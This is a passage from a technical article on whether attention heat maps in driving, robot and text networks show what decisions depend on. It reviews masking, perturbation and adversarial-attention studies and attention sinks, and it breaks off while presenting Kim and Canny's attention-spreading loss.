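# When visual attention misleads: attended regions, used regions, and penalties that try to align them

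## What an attention map shows and what a decision depends on

An attention map records how much weight a neural network gives to each region of an image when it combines what it has computed for all of them. Engineers lay the map over the image as a heat map, in which the heavily weighted regions glow. Many driving networks, game-playing agents and robots now come with one. Such a network, called a *controller* or a *policy*, takes in images and outputs actions, such as a steering angle, a move in a game or a motion of an arm. Researchers often offer the heat map as an explanation of the action. Whether it explains the action depends on what the controller would have done if the glowing region had looked different, which cannot be determined from the attention weights alone.

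Suppose a car brakes while its attention map highlights a pedestrian at the kerb. The car may have braked for the pedestrian, but the image also contains a van with its brake lights on, and a controller that brakes only for the van could produce the same map. We can test the pedestrian's role by removing the pedestrian from the scene, changing nothing else, and running the controller again. If the car drives on, the pedestrian caused the braking in the ordinary sense. If it brakes just as hard, either the pedestrian played no part or the scene contained another sufficient reason to brake.

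*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm tracks the objects in a video in which the car stops. For each object, it masks the object in every frame, deletes it from the list of tracked objects, and has a driving model score "Go" and "Stop" again. It selects the object whose removal gives the highest "Go" score as the one the car stopped for. *DROID* (2021), a later version, keeps this procedure. One weakness is that the procedure always selects an object, even when the model still strongly favors "Stop" whichever object is removed.

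An *intervention* is a deliberate change of this kind to the input or to the network's internal state. The output's *dependence* on a region is how much the output changes when that region changes and the rest stays fixed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance, and identifies 26 existing methods for explaining models that use it.

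### Soft attention

In the standard design, the early layers of the network turn the image into a grid of regions and compute a list of numbers for each, the feature vector x_i of region i. A small scoring function then gives every region a score e_i, which depends on x_i and usually also on the network's current internal state. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

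The weights are positive and sum to one. The network multiplies each feature vector by its weight and adds up the results to get the *context vector*:

c = Σ_i α_i x_i

Later layers compute the action from c. The attention is "soft" because every region gets some share, which keeps the whole computation smooth and lets ordinary gradient-based training adjust the scores along with everything else. ("Hard" attention instead draws one region at random with probability α_i, and needs a different training method.)

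*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) introduced the soft version for words in a sentence. It describes the weighted sum as an "expected annotation", the average vector one would get if α_i were the probability that word i is the relevant one. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied the method to images in a network that writes captions. They read α_i either as the probability that location i is the right place to focus or as the relative importance of location i in blending the feature vectors together. The second reading is correct, but it covers only importance in the blend. People who look at a heat map usually take it to show importance for the output, which the formula doesn't imply. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, make the same distinction for a driving planner. They distinguish an attention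 weight, which describes how strongly the network routes information from an object into an output and mixes it in there, from the object's causal impact on the output's value.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) use the textbook softmax weights in a steering network but place the weighted vectors side by side instead of adding them, because this improved their predictions. The change matters for interpretation because the next layer can multiply each region's vector by a different amount, and so undo a low weight or cancel a high one.

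### Three families of heat map

A *saliency map* is any heat map of the importance of image regions, and attention is only one way to make one.

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel and display its size, which takes only one backward pass through the network. The derivative describes the response to a tiny change, which can differ from the response to a large one, such as removing a pedestrian. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) shows how large this difference can be in Inception, a well-known image classifier. As images were scaled up from black, the score for most of them levelled off at around a fifth of full intensity. At full intensity, the gradients were therefore small even for features the classifier had learned to rely on.

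Perturbation methods hide or alter one patch after another and record how the output changes. They require a forward pass per patch, but they intervene on the input directly. Covert and colleagues show that these methods differ in how they remove a feature (with zeros, blurring, or samples from other data), which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize the results as one number per feature. A difference in any of these choices can make two perturbation maps of the same decision disagree.

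Attention maps require no extra computation, since the network has to compute the weights anyway, and this probably explains much of their popularity. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, which covers systems where one network makes the main driving decisions, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) found several systems with built-in attention but no notable use of gradient maps. They also describe VisualBackProp, a fast heuristic for finding the pixels that most influence steering, and a test of it in which researchers shifted the salient regions sideways instead of masking them. The predicted steering changed in proportion to the shift, almost as much as when they shifted the entire image. This is good evidence that the steering depended on the highlighted regions as a group, though the test doesn't show whether it depended on each one.

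### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is *plausible* if it looks right to people, and *faithful* to the degree that it ranks regions by how much the model actually depends on them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two. In their invented example, a text system's explanations highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these explanations, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could see whether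 a map is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores it as overlap with regions that experts have marked, so a heat map for pneumonia does well if it covers the part of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. For driving, the natural counterpart is where a human driver looks, but gaze is an imperfect record of what a driver uses. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and still pulls out in front of it. It also reports that experienced drivers can hold their lane with peripheral vision alone. A controller's heat map could therefore match human gaze perfectly and still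 misrepresent what both the controller and the human use.

An implausible map can be more useful than a plausible one. If a controller steers by the shadow of a guard rail, a faithful map will highlight the shadow, and an engineer who discards the map because it looks odd will miss the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful map may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on such an explanation when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Training a model to use the right evidence does not automatically make its maps faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several such training methods on data with a planted shortcut, a cue that gives the answer away without being the intended evidence. One method could make models more robust to a change in the shortcut and more inclined to use the foreground, while lowering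 the measured fidelity of their explanations. The paper therefore treats fidelity as a separate axis. It also cautions that a high fidelity score shows only that the map describes the model's present decision process well, and that process may rest on the wrong evidence.

One can test a map's faithfulness by erasing regions of the input. Erasing the regions the map ranks highest should change the output, and erasing those it ranks lowest should not. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines the ideal strictly, as a map that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg think that no method will meet a strict standard everywhere, since any explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong on some inputs. They call for reporting degrees of faithfulness per model, per task or per kind of input. That seems right for controllers,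 since a map might be more faithful on an empty motorway than at a junction.

### A worked example with three regions

A controller with three regions and one output is enough to show why measuring dependence takes more care than it seems to. Let the output y be a braking signal, with higher values for harder braking. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that each region has a *readout* r_i, the output that the layer would give if all the attention were on that region. Then y = Σ α_i r_i. The pedestrian has weight 0.7 and readout 0.1, the van's brake lights have weight 0.2 and readout 2.0, and an open gap in the next lane has weight 0.1 and readout −1.0. The output is

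y = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37

The heat map shows a bright pedestrian, a dim van and a very dim gap.

If we set the pedestrian's weight to zero and leave the others unchanged, the output falls to 0.30, a change of 0.07. If we do the same for the van, the output falls to −0.03, a change of 0.40. The car was braking for the van, although 70 per cent of the attention was on the pedestrian, which affected the output least of the three regions.

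But a softmax never produces weights that sum to 0.3, the total left after removing the pedestrian. One could reasonably rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, as they would if the pedestrian's region had not been available to attend to. With this *renormalising*, removing the pedestrian raises the van's weight from 0.2 to about 0.67 and the gap's from 0.1 to about 0.33, and the output rises to 1.0, a change of 0.63. Removing the van instead lowers the output to about −0.04, a change of 0.41. The pedestrian now matters more than the van, which reverses their earlier ranking.

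A third option keeps the weights fixed and replaces a region's contents with a neutral value, such as the average of the three readouts (about 0.37). The table shows how much each intervention changes the output.

| Region | Weight | Readout | Weight set to zero | Set to zero, others renormalised | Contents replaced by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
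| Van | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gap | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The three columns rank the regions differently. Even the direction of the pedestrian's effect depends on the method. Zeroing its weight makes the car brake slightly less, but zeroing it and renormalising the rest makes the car brake much harder. With renormalising, the output changes by α_i (y − r_i) / (1 − α_i), so a region's effect depends on how far its readout r_i is from the present output y, as well as on its weight. The pedestrian's region adds almost nothing to the sum, but it reduces braking by holding weight that would otherwise go mostly to the van. A region whose readout equalled y could hold 90 per cent of the attention, and removing it with renormalising would not change the output.

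How much a decision depends on a region is defined only for a particular intervention, so no single column is the true one. Zeroing a region's weight measures how much of the sum came through that region. Renormalising the remaining weights measures what would happen if the region were not there to attend to, and replacing its contents measures what would happen if it held nothing in particular. Masking the image pixels differs from all three because the network then recomputes both the features and the scores.

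Faithfulness scores have the same problem. *DeepFaith* (2025) shows that several standard metrics share the core idea of correlating the saliency of the perturbed parts with the effect of perturbing them. If we apply that idea to the table by computing the rank correlation between the attention weights and each column, the same attention map scores −0.5 when the weights are set to zero, 1.0 with renormalising and 0.5 with averaged contents. Three regions are far too few for these correlations to mean much, but a metric on a real image involves the same choice of perturbation.

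Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, ran into a milder form of this with a real network. Theirs was a vision transformer, a design that cuts the image into square patches and passes a vector for each patch, called a token, through many layers of attention. It predicted which of four actions (move forward, slow down, turn left, turn right) a driving scene allows. On 1,000 test images they took six kinds of saliency map and hid the top-ranked parts, up to 20 per cent, in three ways: they replaced the pixels with the image's average colour, set the tokens to zero, or set the attention weights to zero. A good map should make accuracy fall quickly. Raw attention from the last layer did worst of the six under all three interventions, so that finding does not hang on the choice of mask. The order of the others did shift. A map that multiplies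 the attention by the size of the vectors it weights came fourth when they masked pixels and second when they masked attention. (The map that came first each time was their own proposal, which is a reason to trust the bottom of the ranking more than the top.)

### Why weight and dependence come apart

The pedestrian in the example had a high weight and a small readout, and real networks offer several routes to the same result.

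Most simply, how much each vector adds to the sum depends on its length as well as its weight, because the sum is made of products α_i x_i. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice the contribution of a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of the vectors before weighting in BERT, a widely used language model, over 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within an attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer), the lengths typically fell between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. That spread is too small to reverse the order of two contributions with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, so for most tokens the weights are a rough guide to what enters the sum.

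Attention weights are misleading for particular tokens. For the marker that separates two passages, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors and the product stayed small. Tokens that receive large weights but contribute little are now called attention sinks. In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched German and English words more accurately using the length of the weighted vectors than using the weights alone. But even this length does not measure how much a decision depends on a token, because later layers may ignore the direction of a long vector, and two long vectors may cancel.

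A second cause is that earlier layers have usually blended other regions into the vector labelled "region 5" by the time attention reads it. In a convolutional network, each vector draws on a window of pixels wider than the cell where the heat map paints it. In a transformer, it can draw on the whole image. If an earlier layer replaces the vectors of two regions with their average, a later layer that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 uses the two original regions equally, and the heat map is badly wrong. As Zhu and colleagues note, earlier work on language models found that tokens become more alike with depth, so maps from the last layer are affected most. A technique called attention rollout is meant to correct for mixing. It multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, after adding an identity matrix to each to represent the skip connections that carry a token's old vector forward unchanged.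 Rollout tracks the mixing but does not account for the size of the vectors or what the other layers do to them.

Some information reaches the decision without passing through the attention weights. A driving network may receive the car's speed as a separate number, and Tampuu and colleagues describe merging such measurements in the middle of the network as the default. Robot policies commonly take the positions of the arm's joints as input. Memory can also bypass attention. The caption network of Xu and colleagues sets the starting state of its memory from a plain average of all regions, and the output layer in Kim and Canny's steering network receives the memory state alongside the attended features. Softmax weights always sum to one, so if a controller brakes purely because the car's speed is above some limit, the attention map will still spread its full weight over the image and won't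 show that the image was irrelevant.

A network can also attend to a region because something relevant might appear there. Kim and Canny's network attends to trees and bushes in the parts of the image where road signs often stand. Removing such a bush doesn't change the steering, because there was no sign. Researchers call this *spurious attention*, meaning attention on a region whose removal leaves the output practically unchanged. The term is a little unfair, because the output might change a great deal if a stop sign were painted over the bush. The controller may well depend on whether a sign is there, even though removing the bush has no effect. Similarly, a driver checks the mirror before changing lanes even if the lane turns out to be empty. Whether such attention counts as a fault depends on what the map is for. It is misleading as an explanation of this particular steering angle,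 but it may be accurate as a description of where the network gathers evidence.

Training can also shape the weights for reasons that have little to do with any one decision. Xu and colleagues added a penalty to their training objective to make the network spread its attention over the whole image in the course of a caption. The penalty grows as the sum of a region's weights over all the words of the caption moves away from one. It improved the captions, but some of the weight on a region at a given moment may be there because the penalty encourages the network to attend to every region at some point.

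### Two limits of masking

Masking is the natural check if attention weights are unreliable, but it can overstate or understate how much a decision depends on a region.

One problem with masking part of an image to test its importance is that the masked image may be unlike anything in the training data. Zhu and colleagues point out that black pixels are not neutral for a vision transformer. The network receives pixel values shifted by the average of the training images, so a black patch can be an extreme value, and the network may respond to the patch's edges. The patch's effect on the output is then mistaken for the effect of removing whatever it covered. A mask cut to the outline of a pedestrian also leaves a pedestrian-shaped hole. Black masks have another problem, which is that they understate the importance of things that are already black. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to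 a gradient method that measures importance relative to an all-black image, since black cars and dark clothing are common on the road, but it also applies to black masks.

Better fillers include local averages, blurring, and content that is likely given the rest of the image. Covert and colleagues argue for the last of these because, they say, only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It requires a good model of what usually appears in such a place, and it may replace a masked pedestrian on a crossing with another pedestrian. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that results also vary with patch size and with whether one tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the correct answer. Some researchers instead delete the salient features from the training data and retrain, so that masked images no longer differ from what the network was trained on.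 But this produces a different network, and its performance without a region does not establish whether or how the original controller used that region.

The other limit is redundancy. Suppose that a junction has two identical red lights and that the controller brakes fully when it detects at least one. Masking either light alone does not change the braking, because the controller still detects the other. Each test therefore gives a dependence of zero, even though the car stopped for the lights. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) analyses the same structure in a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off at 1. With both inputs at 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero, so using gradients instead of masks does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg trace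 the underlying difficulty to an assumption behind all heat maps, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The two red lights do not contribute independently, and a single number per region cannot show that either light alone would be enough.

Masking both lights at once reveals the dependence, but only if someone thinks to test that pair. An image with 100 regions has 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples. A systematic alternative is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, which averages the effect of adding a region over every possible order of adding the regions. It assigns half of the braking to each light. The exact calculation needs the controller's output for every subset of regions, and the number of subsets doubles with each added region, so in practice people estimate the value from samples. Many of the subsets are images with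 most of the scene missing, so the controller again receives inputs unlike any in training.

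## Classifiers whose attention was swapped or whose weights were randomised

The best-known dispute over whether attention explains a decision concerns text classifiers, and people who study controllers have since borrowed its arguments. Jain and Wallace (2019) began it in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

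They tested both on recurrent networks that read a text forwards and backwards and keep a vector, the hidden state, for every word. Soft attention then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles.

### Correlations and swapped weights

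For each text, Jain and Wallace computed the gradient of the output with respect to each word while holding the attention weights fixed. They also removed each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed (leave-one-out). They ranked the words by each measure and compared both rankings with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70 per cent of all pairs of words in the same order. Average τ across the datasets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out.

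These correlations are weak, but neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. A long text also contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. They reply that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset. Their more telling result came from replacing the recurrent layers with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, which raised attention's correlation with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that mixing is the main cause of the weak correlations, since a recurrent hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

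To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace froze the hidden states and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights 100 times per text often made little difference. In one negative film review, where the original attention highlighted the word "waste", the median change in predicted probability was 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the film review, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" but give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace conclude that either heat map is misleading, since the two words cannot both have been responsible.

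The one clear exception was detecting diabetes in discharge notes, where moving the network's attention did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

The readouts in the earlier braking example help to explain why the search succeeds so easily. Before the network squashes its output into a probability, the output is a weighted average of one readout per hidden state. If the recurrent layers have spread the "negative" classification through all the hidden states, every readout is strongly negative, and so is every possible weighted average. Squashing then shrinks the differences between these averages. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6, but with a tolerance of 0.01, any average below about −3.9 is close enough.

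So the experiment shows that the prediction hardly depends on where the attention lies, given the hidden states. The prediction could still depend on the word "waste", which may have made all the hidden states negative. Similarly, swapping a controller's attention weights over frozen features tests whether the steering needs that particular weighting, but testing whether the steering depends on the pedestrian requires changing the pedestrian.

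### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to two premises of the swapping experiment.

In a trained network, a scoring function computes the attention weights, which it learned to do together with all the other layers. Jain and Wallace instead treated the weights as quantities an experimenter can set freely, and fitted a new set to each text separately. They did not show a network that would produce these weights by itself, so it is unclear why the weights should count as a rival account of what the network did. They concede part of this objection, noting that the attention module might itself score their adversarial weights as unlikely.

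The other premise is that an explanation must be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers an explanation, not *the* explanation, and that a second one does not make the first false. They add that alternatives are bound to exist when a network reduces many weights to one number. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve. Much the same applies to a steering network that reduces a grid of image regions to one angle.

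Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the map is meant to show. At the earlier junction with two identical red lights, a map that highlights the left light is correct if it means that this light was enough to make the car stop, but wrong if it means that the car would have driven on without it. Jain and Wallace would prefer a map that highlights every sufficient reason, though they allow that one might settle for less. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for uniqueness if the question is whether high attention on certain words led the network to its prediction, but reject it if an explanation need only be plausible.

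The stricter reading seems right for controllers, because an engineer who looks at a heat map of a braking car wants to know what would have happened without the highlighted object. But the swapping experiment can't answer that question, because it never altered an object. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, without much theory. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, later argued that the formal arguments against attention were wrong. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that has an effect and claim that this part, rather than the raw heat map, plays a causal role in tasks where context matters.

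### Baselines and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention, by retraining them with attention fixed at equal weights for all words. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960 on one, 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). It fell further for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news articles because a network that does equally well without learned attention is a poor place to test whether attention explains anything. The same check is easy to run on a driving network, and one that steers equally well with uniform attention gives little reason to read meaning into its attention map.

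They then trained eight copies of each network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies produced similar attention on short film-review sentences, but their attention varied considerably on discharge notes from patients without diabetes. The very different attention maps that Jain and Wallace had found for those notes therefore look less remarkable.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether the learned weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours, and varied the weights used to combine the words. On the long film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights taken from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task, but this does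 not show that the network depended on those words. A similar result for a controller would show only that the attention map picks out useful parts of the road.

Their main contribution was an adversary that respects the link between attention and network. Instead of fitting weights to one text at a time, they trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text it minimises

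L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of weights are equal and grows as they diverge. The KL term is subtracted, so training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's, and the coefficient λ sets the size of the reward. At λ = 0 the adversary is trained only to match the original's predictions. Raising λ shows how far the attention weights can move and how much the predictions change as a result.

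| λ | Film reviews: map distance | Film reviews: F1 | Diabetes: map distance | Diabetes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.906 | 0.098 | 0.779 |
| 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.907 | 0.385 | 0.781 |
| 0.0002 | 0.059 | 0.906 | 0.409 | 0.775 |
| 0.0005 | 0.141 | 0.905 | 0.494 | 0.759 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.690 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.888 | 0.693 | 0.645 |

The distance in the table is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. On film reviews, the attention map can move most of the way to that maximum without measurably lowering the score. On diabetes, the score holds at first but drops quickly once the distance exceeds about 0.5, and it ends below the 0.706 that equal weights achieve. Wiegreffe and Pinter interpret most of their curves as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they insist that the text-by-text search greatly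 exaggerated how easy it is.

The simple classifier mostly did poorly with the adversary's weights, scoring only 0.700 on film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original attention had learned something that the adversary's had not. But the adversary itself predicted well with those weights, probably because its recurrent layers could learn to carry the relevant information to whichever words it attended to. If so, its odd attention map may describe the adversary correctly, because the adversary is a different network from the original.

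This result implies that two controllers could steer identically with different attention maps, and that neither map need be false. It also matters for training penalties that pull a map towards a target, because they use much the same kind of loss with the sign reversed. If a map can change this much while the predictions stay the same, a better-looking map after such training is weak evidence that the controller now uses different parts of the image.

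### Randomised weights and randomised labels

For images, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers, including Inception, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original.

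Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout, even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

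Two other methods fell in between. One multiplies the gradient by the image, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. Their maps still visibly showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomised, because multiplying by the image keeps its outlines regardless of the gradient. But the signs in the maps, which mark evidence for or against the class, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

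Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels with over 95 per cent accuracy. These networks learned no real relation between digits and their names. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

A tiny network with one 3×3 filter shows how such pictures can arise. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter outputs are switched on. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map traces the edges even if the filter is random. This is a problem for anyone who judges driving maps by eye, because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all strong edges, and an edge detector with no controller behind it would highlight them too.

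*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation, finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Its modified test uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When an image has only one object, the map probably can't change much. Driving scenes are more like the two-object images, so the original failures may not carry over to driving.

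The test is useful mainly for rejecting maps. If a controller's map does not change when the controller's parameters are randomised, the map cannot help to debug the controller. Passing is much less informative, because a map can be sensitive to the parameters and still rank the regions wrongly. An attention map would very likely pass, because its weights depend on trained parameters.

### Attention sinks

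In transformers, the trained weights themselves cause another problem. They produce attention sinks, the tokens introduced earlier that receive heavy attention but contribute almost nothing. A head must distribute its attention weight even when no token is relevant to it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sinks in vision transformers tend to be background patches near the image border, and they attract attention across very different images. Their vectors are unusually long.

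*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) restates the claims of the 2024 work that made these tokens widely known. According to that work, large networks reuse patches with redundant content as scratch space, and these patches lose local detail and take on information about the whole image. As a remedy, it proposed training with *registers*, extra tokens that correspond to no patch and can serve as the scratch space instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar result without retraining by editing the activity of the neurons that create the long vectors.

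Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, looked for sinks in multimodal models, which feed image patches to a language model so it can answer questions about a picture. The same irrelevant patches drew attention whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup". When they blocked the attention from text to these patches, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches reduced it significantly, which rules out the explanation that the model just had more patches than it needed.

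Shifting part of the sinks' attention weight to other patches in selected heads improved the scores slightly, from 62.0 to 63.5 on one question-answering benchmark. Doing so in every head left the model unable to produce answers, and it scored zero. The model may need the weight a sink holds even if it doesn't need the sink's content, much as the pedestrian in the braking example mattered by keeping weight away from the van.

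*VisiPruner* (2025) offers a likely explanation for why blocking the sinks did no harm. In one example, the visual sinks held about 0.053 of the attention, and the text sinks gained about 0.051 after the visual sinks were removed, so nearly all the freed attention went to other sinks. The vectors that attention adds to the sum are also unusually short for visual sinks, so removing them took little from the sum.

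Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, separate sinks that arise in the vision encoder from those that arise in the language model. In the model they studied, an ordinary patch received 0.15 per cent of the attention on average, an encoder sink 1.13 per cent and a language-model sink 1.27 per cent. When they gave the language model only the encoder sinks, it did well on questions about the general content of simple images. Removing those sinks helped on questions about local detail in complex images. They conclude that encoder sinks summarise the scene.

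Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They report that encoder sinks are nearly identical across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and that the language model largely ignores them. Pruning both kinds of sink barely changed the average benchmark score, from 52.7 to 52.8. A few very large shared coordinates can push cosine similarity close to 1 even if the others differ from image to image, so that figure is less decisive than it looks. The pruning result is stronger evidence, but it is compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding. As with the two red lights, the sinks and the remaining patches may each be enough on their own to answer a broad question. The two groups do seem to contradict each other, though, on how much attention the encoder sinks receive.

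*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes sinks in a robot controller, whose attention settled on a few image cells regardless of their content. The cause was the pretrained position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each cell lies. One cell had an embedding of length 313, against an average of 22. Adding new registers did not help at first because the old cells still acted as sinks. The developers then copied the embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers, gave those cells ordinary embeddings, and added built-in sinks to every attention layer. Afterwards, in a popcorn-making task, the attention followed the bag that the robot was reaching for.

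The new map is certainly more plausible, but that does not show that the arm's motion depends on the bag. One could test this by masking the bag and, as Kang and colleagues did, comparing the effect with that of masking the same number of randomly chosen cells.

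## A steering network whose attended regions were masked one by one

In 2017, Kim and Canny tested a steering network by masking each attended region of the road scene in turn and measuring how the steering changed. More than half of the regions had no effect on the steering when masked, so Kim and Canny deleted them from the heat map.

### The network and its data

Kim and Canny take video from a single camera behind the windscreen and shrink each frame to 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers turn the frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each with a vector of 64 numbers. A cell covers 8 by 8 pixels on the heat map, but because of the sizes and spacing of the filters, its vector depends on a window more than 50 pixels across, in an image only 80 pixels high.

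The next component is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its memory at every frame. This memory and a cell's vector determine the cell's attention weight, and the 200 weighted vectors then enter the LSTM side by side. The output is the inverse turning radius, which is one divided by the radius of the circle the car is following, so it is zero on a straight road. Kim and Canny prefer it to the steering angle because the right angle for a given bend depends on the vehicle.

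The data came from about 16 hours of driving recorded in California, or more than 1.2 million frames. About 7 hours came from the company Comma.ai (highways and towns, by day and night), 8 from the online school Udacity (towns, by day) and 1 from HCE, a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (highways, by day). Frames in which the car was almost stationary were left out. The network controls only the steering, so a car ahead could be vital for braking but rightly have little influence on the network's output.

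### From heat map to tested regions

An attention map varies smoothly, so each region needs a boundary before it can be masked. Kim and Canny enlarge the 10 by 20 map to the size of the image and scatter 500 points over it at random, with more points where the attention is higher. A cell with a tenth of the attention gets about 50 points, and an average cell gets two or three. They treat time as a third dimension, so that points on the same object in successive frames can be grouped together. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups points that have enough close neighbours and discards isolated ones as noise.

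For each cluster, or "blob", Kim and Canny draw the convex hull in each frame, which is the smallest outline without dents that contains all the points. They set every pixel inside the hull to zero, run the network again and compare its performance with and without the blob. They keep a blob on the map only if masking it makes a difference. They call this causal filtering.

On Comma.ai, 62 per cent of the blobs were spurious, and on HCE 58 per cent were. The paper gives no figure for Udacity, which it describes as the hardest of the three datasets because it consists mostly of residential roads with many turns at junctions.

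Kim and Canny explain this by pointing to the trees and bushes mentioned earlier, which the network has to attend to in case they turn out to be street signs or other vehicles. This is a sensible account of attention in general, but it fits less well when the network controls only steering, because most road signs call for a change of speed. It also predicts that the steering would respond if a relevant object appeared in place of the bush, but they report no test of that.

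### The penalty for spreading attention

Some of the spurious blobs could also come from the training objective. Kim and Canny borrowed the penalty that Xu and colleagues had used to spread attention over an image in the course of a caption. For a clip of T frames and a grid of L cells, they print the loss as

Σ_t |u_t − û_t| + λ Σ_i (1 − Σ_t α_t,i)

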